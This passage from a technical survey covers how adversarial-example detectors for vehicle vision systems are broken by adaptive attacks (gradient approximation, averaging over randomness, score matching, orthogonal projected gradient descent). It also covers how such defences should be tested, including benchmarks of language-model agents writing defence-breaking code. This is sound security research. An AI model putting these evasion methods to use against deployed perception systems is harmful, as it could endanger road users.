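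| Disagreement when random units are off | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |

Carlini and Wagner attacked a separate detection network by merging it with the classifier into a single network with one additional class, "adversarial". This class scores highest exactly when the detector would flag the input, so an ordinary attack that reaches one of the other classes fools both networks. The attack succeeded on every MNIST digit, with a change only 13% larger than was needed without the detector. For the detector that examined activations, the increase was 34%, and the altered pictures still looked the same as the originals. In the linear model, these increases correspond to c values of about 0.5 and 0.7.

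The only detector that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken was the Bayesian uncertainty test that Ma and colleagues compared with LID. It runs the classifier 30 times per input, with random units switched off. Their first joint attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the inputs. They traced the failure to an objective whose values varied too widely in size for the search to work. They then attacked a collection of networks, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and 98% of attacks succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust. On CIFAR-10, the successful attack had to change images about five times as much as usual, but people still could not see the difference. The defence would be hard to fit into a frame interval, because 30 runs of a 25 ms classifier take 750 ms unless they run in parallel.

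Some apparent signs of an attack were artifacts of the dataset. One detector relied on the finding that adversarial digits vary along directions in which normal digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner found that these directions consisted mostly of pixels at the edge of the image, which are nearly always black in MNIST. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged, and the same test showed no difference between normal and adversarial images on CIFAR-10. Kernel density also failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images lay in a denser region than their originals.

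### When the gradient misleads the evaluator

A failed attack may mean that no adversarial input exists, or only that the search did not find one. In gradient masking, a defence leaves adversarial inputs in place but makes the gradient useless for finding them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. They found that adversarial training did not rely on it, and the CIFAR-10 network they tested, from Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under their attacks.

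Rounding is a simple way to mask a gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, although a larger change can still fool the classifier. Evaluators therefore run the real defence forwards but replace the rounding step when they compute the gradient. Since rounding changes each pixel only slightly, they can treat the step as if it left the pixel unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps usually leads to an adversarial input. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

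Other defences are easier to attack using gradients from a larger area around the picture. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its output jumps when the picture changes by as little as 0.1%, so the gradient at one point is almost no guide to nearby points. They averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture. This reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%, compared with the 50.0% its designers had reported. The defence had therefore made adversarial training much less effective.

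Randomness causes a similar problem because the gradient for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The remedy is to average the gradient over n draws at every step of the attack:

∇ₓ(average of fᵣ(x)) ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓfᵣᵢ(x)

where fᵣ is the network's output for the random draw r. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. An attack with one draw per step left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 35%, and averaging over 40 draws reduced it to 15%. For an adversarially trained version, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, whereas adversarial training without the random step kept more than 40%.

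An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the randomness at each step. Another random defence kept about 57% accuracy when its designers ran several separate attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations. An attack that used the gradient through the whole random process reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence. Randomised defences for vehicles, such as Sardino and LeapNet, need the same kind of test before anyone can rely on their results.

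### Imitating a genuine picture

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an attack designed for the defence, but these attacks were often too weak. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of each below its published figure. They contacted all thirteen groups of designers, and twelve confirmed that the attacks worked.

One such detector adds random noise to a picture and checks how the class scores change. It detects standard attacks by where they stop relative to the decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the boundary, where a little noise changes the network's answer. PGD continues far past it, where the network is more confident than it would be for a normal picture.

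Tramèr and colleagues avoided both extremes by choosing a genuine picture xₜ from another class and changing x until its class scores matched:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

where z is the list of class scores. If the match is good, a detector that examines these scores has little left to notice. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% for changes of up to 8 brightness levels. Matching the scores reduced it to 17%, or to 10% for a stronger version of the detector that tries ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector flagged nothing.

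The attack had to match ten numbers at once and still succeeded within the original perturbation budget. This supports the explanation that adversarial regions contain inputs that also meet further conditions. Tramèr and colleagues note that in earlier work, such matching was difficult for adversarially trained networks. That fits the finding by Paiton and colleagues that adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from the inputs and leaves fewer inconspicuous adversarial directions.

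The most resilient detector in the study also used adversarial training. It combines a separate detector for each class, trained to reject altered pictures from other classes. The designers' attack had raised whichever wrong class's detector score was already highest, even if the classifier had chosen a different wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time, so that the classifier chose that class and its detector accepted the picture. At a 5% false positive rate, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for the other. More steps and restarts reduced accuracy by only another percentage point. The better version therefore has some robustness, but less than ordinary adversarial training provides.

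### Steps that do not undo each other

The joint objective also has a weakness that makes detectors look safer than they are. If λ is too high, the attack produces an input that looks harmless but that the classifier still labels correctly, and if λ is too low, the classifier mislabels the input but the detector flags it. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this perturbation waste, because the attack uses some of its limited perturbation on a condition it has already met.

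Their solution needs no λ. They aimed at a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. At each step, the attack works on the classifier if the input does not have that label, and on the detector otherwise. In the orthogonal version, the attack also removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal, as u − cv does in the linear model. The paper's formula, read in the usual notation, subtracts the wrong projection and would not produce a right angle, but the accompanying text describes the method correctly.

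They attacked four detectors that nobody had broken before:

- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training, so that attacks drift towards them and become recognisable.
- Dense-layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations.
- The sensitivity detector compares the classifier with another one that sees a transformed picture.
- The steganalysis detector examines differences between neighbouring pixels.

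The table shows how often the better of their two attacks produced the intended wrong label without an alarm.

| Detector | Success in the original evaluation | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 0.01, 50% false positives | Budget 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% | 92% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% | 87% |
| Sensitivity | at most 9% | 93% | 77% | 98% |
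| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% | 62% |

With the larger budget and a 5% false positive rate, the attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. Even a threshold that rejected half of all harmless pictures stopped only a minority of attacks at that budget. At this strict threshold, attacks on three of the detectors succeeded more often as the budget grew, as the explanation predicts. The steganalysis result is less certain than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector in simplified form.

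### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021) gives a more general reason for doubt than these failures, which could all be due to particular designs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proves that a detector robust up to a distance ε can be used to build a classifier robust up to ε/2.

Here a "detector" means a classifier that can also refuse to answer. It is robust for a picture x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered picture within ε of x, either gives the correct label or refuses. The new classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

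1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different input x′, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. Since the detector accepted x′, the label of x′ must be correct.

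The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The new classifier is far too slow to use, because searching every input in a region is intractable for a deep network. But it needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, so even a slow classifier with much higher robustness would be a surprise.

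He used the result to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he added up the false positive rate, the rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and subtracted the total from 100%, unless the paper gave a robust accuracy directly. He then compared this claimed accuracy with that of the best classifiers he knew of at half the budget. Some of the results were:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
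|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, l2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20 brightness levels | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, l2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Noise test described above | CIFAR-10, 8 brightness levels | at least 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier better than any known. Many of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as claims about all attacks, which is more than some of the designers intended. Passing the check does not prove robustness, since the noise test passed even though the score-matching attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

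### What the proof means for a fast detector

Suppose a company sells a detector that takes 2 ms per frame. The company claims that the classifier is wrong on 5% of clean pictures, and that the detector flags 1% of harmless pictures and misses 2% of attacks of up to 8 brightness levels. The claimed accuracy is then at least 92%, which implies a classifier with 92% accuracy against attacks of up to 4 levels. The best figure in Tramèr's comparison was 79%. The detector's speed does not make the claim more plausible. It would make the slow classifier easier to test, since 1,000 search steps at 30 ms each take only 30 seconds, although such a short search might miss the acceptable input.

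The proof leaves room for more modest detectors. It also works in reverse, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if any other input within ε/2 of it would get a different label. The option to reject can therefore increase the budget a system withstands by up to a factor of two. But a detector built this way is right on clean pictures only as often as the original classifier is right under attack. With the 79% classifier, it could reject or mislabel up to 21% of harmless frames, which is too many for any car. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees match the theory closely. One detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at 8 levels, and one classifier had 39% at 4 levels.

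The proof also does not show that adversarial inputs are easy to find. A detector might miss inputs that exist but that no practical search can find. Tramèr leaves open whether an efficient version of the construction exists, but considers one unlikely with this method.

Patches are another exception, and an important one for vehicles, so the theorem doesn't limit what a patch detector can achieve. The proof relies on two changes of size ε/2 adding up to a change of at most ε, but patch sizes don't combine this way. If one small sticker covers the top left corner of a picture and another covers the bottom right, no single small sticker can produce the combined change.

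### Attackers with less knowledge, control and time

The practical limits on attacking a real car each make an attack harder, but none of them is a reliable defence. Defenders can argue from these limits that the studies assume an attacker no car will meet. Someone with a printed sticker cannot set individual pixels in the camera image, may not have the detector's parameters and cannot try thousands of versions on a moving car.

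Limiting what an attacker knows helps the defender less than it seems. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half between an attacker and a defender. The attacker trained a copy of the classifier with the extra "adversarial" class, attacked the copy, and fooled the defender's version 98% of the time without querying it. The average change to the image was 5.3, more than twice what a fully informed attacker needed. But attacking an unprotected classifier in the same way took a change of 5.1, so the detector added only 4%. Against kernel density detection, the attack worked equally well with only 5% of the training data.

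Transfer attacks are less reliable when the perturbation must be small. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best ones typically succeed less than half of the time. Keeping the model secret is therefore a real obstacle to an attacker who must keep changes invisible, but less of an obstacle to one who can use a large sticker. A manufacturer that sells thousands of identical cars cannot count on secrecy, because an attacker can buy one.

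The attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet, using one graphics card. That is too slow for an attacker who must alter live frames, but not for one who prepares an object in advance, such as a poster.

Defenders' best argument is that attackers lack control over viewing conditions, so a printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles. In the outdoor test of AdROD, a printed patch rarely worked against AdROD-I, but its makers had not designed it to defeat AdROD. The FlyTrap umbrella is evidence against the defenders' argument, because it hardly ever triggered PercepGuard once the attackers took that check into account, at least on recorded video.

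### Joint attacks in recent work

Several recent detector papers test attacks on the classifier and detector together, but these tests vary in strength. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses orthogonal steps as well as a joint objective with three values of λ and five repeated runs. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses four joint attacks with up to 100 steps. *USAD* (2026) subtracts the detection score from the classifier's loss, which fixes λ at 1. If that attack failed, it would be weaker evidence that the detector is robust, since a poor choice of λ is one of the main causes of perturbation waste.

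Results from the past two years are mixed. In the 2026 tests by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, a joint attack made the LID detector worse than guessing for one model and dataset, but only slightly weaker for another. *RAID* (2025) tested a different kind of detector, which recognises AI-generated images, and found that good performance on unaltered images did not carry over to attacked ones, though the perturbation budgets were large, at 16 and 32 brightness levels. Perturbations made for one detector often fooled others of a similar design, so an attacker might not need access to the detector in use.

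Some designers respond by training the detector on joint attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) alternates between finding inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector and training the detector to flag them. This is adversarial training applied to the detector, and it likewise depends on a strong attack. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which also trains a detector on difficult examples, acknowledges that detection can remain as hard as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed.

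## How should a real-time defence be tested?

Nearly all the detectors that informed attackers broke had done well in their designers' own tests. A more demanding test starts with digital attacks that are easy to run and ends with a vehicle that has to react. A defence that fails the digital attacks does not need to be tested in a vehicle. The tester should set the detector's threshold at the start and keep it, because otherwise it is tempting to report attack results at a low threshold and false alarms at a high one.

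### Describing the attacker

Before running any attack, the tester should write down what the attacker knows, what they can access, how large a change they can make and how long they have. Otherwise, the defence's designer can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic.

For a defence that protects stop signs, the description of the attacker might read as follows. The attacker knows all the networks' parameters and the detector's threshold, but not the random numbers that the car draws while driving. They can stick one printed sheet of up to 20 × 20 cm on the sign, but cannot alter the camera's data. They have a month and one graphics card to design the sheet, and cannot change it once the car is in view. The month matters more than the last few milliseconds, because the attacker can use it to run an attack that averages over many viewing angles and random draws.

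Testing a defence at a single perturbation budget can miss a sudden collapse just above it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) therefore tests its networks at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels. Results also depend on the choice of norm. For ten leading CIFAR-10 networks, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points when the test covers several norms.

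### A baseline that adds no delay

Adversarial training happens before a network goes into use, so an adversarially trained network takes no longer per frame than an ordinary one of the same design. A just-in-time defence has to outperform that network, or improve it, to justify the milliseconds it adds.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard for such networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with normally trained ones. The table gives the most robust model in each category. AutoAttack is the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

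| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy of the best normally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8 levels | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8 levels | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4 levels | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

In late 2020, the best model on RobustBench scored 65.87% in the first of these categories, and a normally trained network scored 0.00%. The newest model that Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unlisted models may do better.

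The last column overstates how much clean accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best normally trained models often have different designs from the robust ones. On ImageNet, Bunzel could match all 30 robust models with a normally trained network of the same or the closest standard design, and the robust models' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average. That is still a large loss for a network used in a car, so a detector that left clean accuracy almost unchanged could be worth having even if it stopped fewer attacks.

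The leading networks may also be too slow for a vehicle, since networks such as WideResNet-94-16 and Swin-L are large. A fair baseline is the vehicle's own network after adversarial training, tested as it will run on the vehicle. Engineers often compress a network's parameters from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers to fit it onto a small computer. *Multi-Partner Project* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes adversarial training much less effective. Both the baseline and the defence therefore need testing after compression.

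The RobustBench leaderboard excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input, because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. This rules out many just-in-time defences, including Sardino, LeapNet, AdROD and diffusion purification, which all use randomness. Their designers therefore have to run the comparison themselves, with attacks that average over the randomness.

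### Standard attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built AutoAttack from four attacks:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-T takes similar steps with a different loss and aims at particular wrong classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
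- Square Attack tries random changes to square blocks of pixels and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy can fail on a very confident network. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the two next best score 2 and 1. The network gives the correct class a probability of about 94%, and the gradient is useful. If the network multiplies all its scores by 10, its answers stay the same, but the probability gets so close to 1 that a computer may round the gradient to zero. The difference of logits ratio avoids this. In its basic form, it is

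−(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_w is the highest score of any wrong class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. It is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75 both before and after the multiplication.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in AutoAttack. If two attacks each leave 60 of 100 images correctly classified, but only 45 are correct under both, the accuracy is 45%. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked. They also fixed all of AutoAttack's settings, so a designer cannot weaken it by choosing poor ones.

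AutoAttack is reliable for adversarially trained networks. For five entries on the 2020 leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget, the defence's own paper reported a lower accuracy than AutoAttack found, but by no more than 0.06 points. AutoAttack also quickly exposes defences that do not work. Four published defences on that leaderboard had accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35% under AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all models without robust training to below 10%.

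Shortened attacks slightly overstate a model's accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, which raised measured accuracies by about 0.5 points. This is harmless if every model in a comparison is tested the same way. Sampling error is often larger. With 1,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

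A defence should be tested with adversarial attacks rather than random noise. Savva and colleagues tested an object detector on aerial pictures of vehicles, with Gaussian noise standing in for an adversarial attack. Adding an infrared camera raised accuracy from 39.9% to 53.3% on clean pictures and from 16.2% to 20.9% under noise. Noise removed about 60% of the detector's accuracy with or without infrared, so the camera did not make the detector noticeably more resistant even to noise.

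### An attack on the whole defence

AutoAttack does not try to evade a separate detector, so passing it is only a minimum requirement. The tester also has to attack the classifier and the detector together, because an informed attacker can often fool both. This requires replacing any step that has no useful gradient, averaging over random draws and trying more than one way of combining the two objectives.

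One version of the network that keeps only its largest activations retained 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on the 2020 leaderboard, while the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced an adversarially trained version to 0.16%. The versions may have differed, but the 18.5% figure would have overstated the design's robustness.

Six of the eight fast defences described above (HyperNeuron, the Taboo Trap, GERALT, Ptolemy, AdvScan, Sardino, LeapNet and AdROD) were given an adaptive test, in which the attacker knew something about the defence. Each test left an obvious gap. For example, AdvScan's attacker only weakened a perturbation and never redirected it, and Sardino's did not average over many random draws. Eight papers are too few to give a rate for the whole field, but they suggest that weak adaptive tests are now a bigger problem than missing ones.

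Someone other than the designer should therefore run a second attack. AI agents can already do part of this work. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave language models the description and code of a published defence and asked them to write a program that breaks it. To build the benchmark, the team searched 612,495 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The team added 24 implementations of published defences from a course on testing robustness, with the code kept as simple as possible.

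| Attacker | Course versions broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Much of the difference between the columns probably comes from the code, since the course contains real defences too. Untidy code may therefore make a defence look robust when it is only awkward to attack. Designers who want a meaningful test should publish clean code with working instructions.

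These results are from July 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, gave a best result of 21% on the research code. Breaking a defence in the benchmark does not conclusively show that the defence is bad, because Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences with poor settings. An agent's failure to break a defence is also only weak evidence that it is robust. Still, running an agent takes little effort and can find bad defences before a human expert spends a week on the better ones.

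### Checking that the attack works

An adaptive attack can fail either because the defence is robust or because the attack is broken, and several simple experiments help to tell which. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist that recommends adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a check that each attack has converged.

An attack with an unlimited budget should succeed on every image. If it succeeds on only 80%, its results at small budgets are unreliable too. The failed test of LID used an attack that did not meet this standard. For a patch attack, an unlimited budget means letting the patch cover the whole sign.

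Accuracy should fall or stay the same as the attack's budget grows, because every change allowed at 4 brightness levels is also allowed at 8. More attack steps should not raise accuracy either. If accuracy is 60% after 100 steps and 45% after 1,000, the attack had not converged after 100 steps, and the tester should keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling.

An attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one without it. If Square Attack or an image made for another network succeeds where the gradient attack fails, or a one-step attack beats PGD, the gradient is misleading. *Auto-ART* includes an automatic test for misleading gradients that recognised 11 of 12 known examples, although with so few examples the true rate could be as low as 64%.

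The attack must also work on the undefended network. One of the patches made by AdROD's informed attackers rarely fooled the undefended detector, so its low success against AdROD is little evidence that the defence works.

### Distance, angle and light

A digital test pastes the patch into a photograph. On the road, the patch looks larger as the car approaches, tilts as the road bends, and loses contrast in shade or glare. These changes can weaken both the attack and the defence. For example, a distant patch may cover too few pixels for a detector to notice it.

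*Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviewed 237 papers and concluded that researchers test most defences against physical attacks under narrow conditions. Different conditions can greatly change the results. The sign looked smaller in the vehicle security challenge than in the AdROD-I designers' own outdoor test, and attacks on AdROD-I succeeded about ten times as often.

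A tester should therefore choose the conditions in advance and report the results for each combination separately. Three approach angles, four kinds of light and two speeds make 24 combinations, and ten drives for each make 240 drives. Each drive covers the whole range of distances. An average over all the drives would hide a patch that works every time in low sun, and an attacker can choose where and when to use the patch.

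Before printing the patch, the attacker should optimise it against the defence and over the same range of distances, angles and light used in the test. A patch designed for one distance may fail at others for reasons unrelated to the defence.

Two controls make the results easier to interpret. Driving past an unaltered sign gives the error rate without an attack. Driving past a sign with an ordinary sticker of the same size shows whether the detector reacts to the attack or to anything unusual. The ordinary umbrella in the test of VOGUES served the same purpose as the sticker.

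### Timing single frames

The tester should measure how long the defence takes on the vehicle's computer, in the power mode it will use, with the rest of the driving software running. The timer should start when the frame arrives and stop when the result reaches the program that acts on it. A graphics processor runs in parallel with the main processor, so a timer that stops when the main processor has sent the work will miss most of the delay. Frames have to be processed one at a time, since an average over a batch can hide how long a single frame takes.

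A relative speed-up doesn't show that a defence runs in real time either. Savva and colleagues report that their purifier runs up to 60 times faster than standard diffusion purification, including on a small Jetson computer. After a 60-fold speed-up, a method that took four seconds per image would still need 67 ms, which is two frame intervals at 30 frames per second.

The mean processing time is a poor measure of how often frames are late, so the results should include a high percentile. At 30 frames per second, a system that meets its deadline on 99% of frames is late once every 3.3 seconds on average. At 99.9% it is late every 33 seconds, and at 99.99% every five and a half minutes. Measuring the 99.99% level takes a long run, because an hour of driving would contain only about 11 late frames. The run should also be long enough for the computer to heat up, since many processors slow down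 when hot.

Late frames may also come in groups. Ten in a row leave the car without a timely result for a third of a second, but the same number spread over an hour may not matter. The tester should therefore record the longest run of missed deadlines as well as the total.

Then the tester repeats the measurement under attack. One set of inputs should be designed to fool the model and another to slow the defence, for example with scenes full of false signs or frames that all trigger the slow part of a cascade. The tester should compare the longer of the two times with the deadline.

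Few published results go this far. The main timing figures for the eight fast defences above are averages, operation counts or results from a simulated chip. The Sardino paper reports the largest deviation from the target, but not while an attacker was trying to slow the system. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues scored 30 defences for autonomous systems on real-time response, adaptability, interpretability and efficiency, but had no criterion for worst-case latency or for attacks designed against the defence. They gave VisionGuard 4.5 out of 5, although Xie and colleagues evaded it at every threshold in a small simulator test.

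### Counting late alarms as failures

Attack results and timing results have to go into one count, because a correct alarm after the deadline does not protect the car. Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 inputs and records what happens to each:

| Outcome | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flags the input in time | 700 | Success, if the car has a safe response |
| No flag, but the label is correct | 150 | Success |
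| No flag, and the label is wrong | 100 | Failure |
| The label is wrong, and the flag comes after the deadline | 50 | Failure |

The failure rate is (100 + 50)/1,000 = 15%. A test on stored images would not enforce the deadline, so it would count the 50 late flags as successes and give a failure rate of 10%. The detector flags 70% of inputs in time. Treating the other 30% as successful attacks would overstate the failure rate, because half of them still receive the correct label.

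The 700 flags count as successes only if the car's fallback works. If it fails in 5% of those cases, that adds 35 failures and raises the failure rate to 18.5%.

A failure rate of 15% does not make the system in the example 85% accurate, because it gives a usable label on only 15% of inputs and triggers a fallback on the other 70%. An adversarially trained network with 75% accuracy under attack fails more often, on 25% of inputs, but it gives the car a correct label on the rest. The detector may be the better choice if the fallback is to ease off the accelerator for a moment, but the adversarially trained network is probably better if the fallback is an emergency stop.

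The tester needs the same count for 1,000 harmless inputs, with the same threshold and deadline. A table of only attacked inputs would hide the false alarms, and a detector that flags everything would have a failure rate of zero.

### Closing the loop

Even the corrected failure rate gives every input equal weight, although the effect of a failure can depend on when it happens. A car that approaches a stop sign may record 150 frames of it, and a defence that fails on 15 of them has a failure rate of 10%. If the 15 failures are scattered, the tracker fills the gaps and the car stops normally, and if they are the first 15, the car stops a little later than usual. If they come just as the planner has to start braking, the car may drive past the stop sign without stopping.

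In a closed-loop test, the system's output controls the vehicle, and the vehicle's movement determines the next camera images. The test measures outcomes such as collisions, missed stops, lost tracks and the smallest distance to a pedestrian. Repeating the drives without an attack shows how often the defence causes needless braking. A recording cannot show how the defence affects driving, because the recorded car follows the same path whatever the defence does.

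The 2026 tests of AdROD are a good model for testing defences in cars. Wu and colleagues let the defended perception system control a simulated car and counted missed stops. This count distinguished the two versions more clearly than the frame counts did. On real roads, they measured only detection. Their simulator test could be more realistic if it also delayed each result by as long as the car's own computer would. Testers can record the delays on that computer, including the longest ones, and replay them in the simulator.

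The 2025 outdoor tests of LeapNet covered speed on a moving vehicle, but without an attack. A full test would need to combine the moving vehicle with an attack, because an attack can change how much work the defence has to do.

The FlyTrap study of 2025 tested the attack on real drones but the consistency checks mostly on recorded video. The attack uses an umbrella to draw the drone closer, and the umbrella fills more of the picture as the drone approaches. This could make the attack stronger or the inconsistency easier to notice. Only a test in which the check can interrupt the flight would show which effect is larger.

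Some drone defences are already assessed by how often they recover from an attack. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe SpecGuard, a 2024 system that helps a drone continue its mission when an attacker feeds its sensors false data. It had a recovery success rate of 92% with 15% overhead. They also note that defences rarely extend beyond perception to planning or control, so a test that ends at the object detector will miss failures in those later stages.

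Closed-loop tests need many drives, because frames from the same drive are not independent, so each drive counts as roughly one observation. If a defence has a true failure rate of p per drive, the chance of no failures in n drives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. Thirty drives without a missed stop are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 10%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 drives without a failure. A simulator can run 300 drives for every combination of attack, speed and light. Testers can then use a smaller number of real drives to check whether the simulator predicts the distances at which the car detects the sign and starts to brake.
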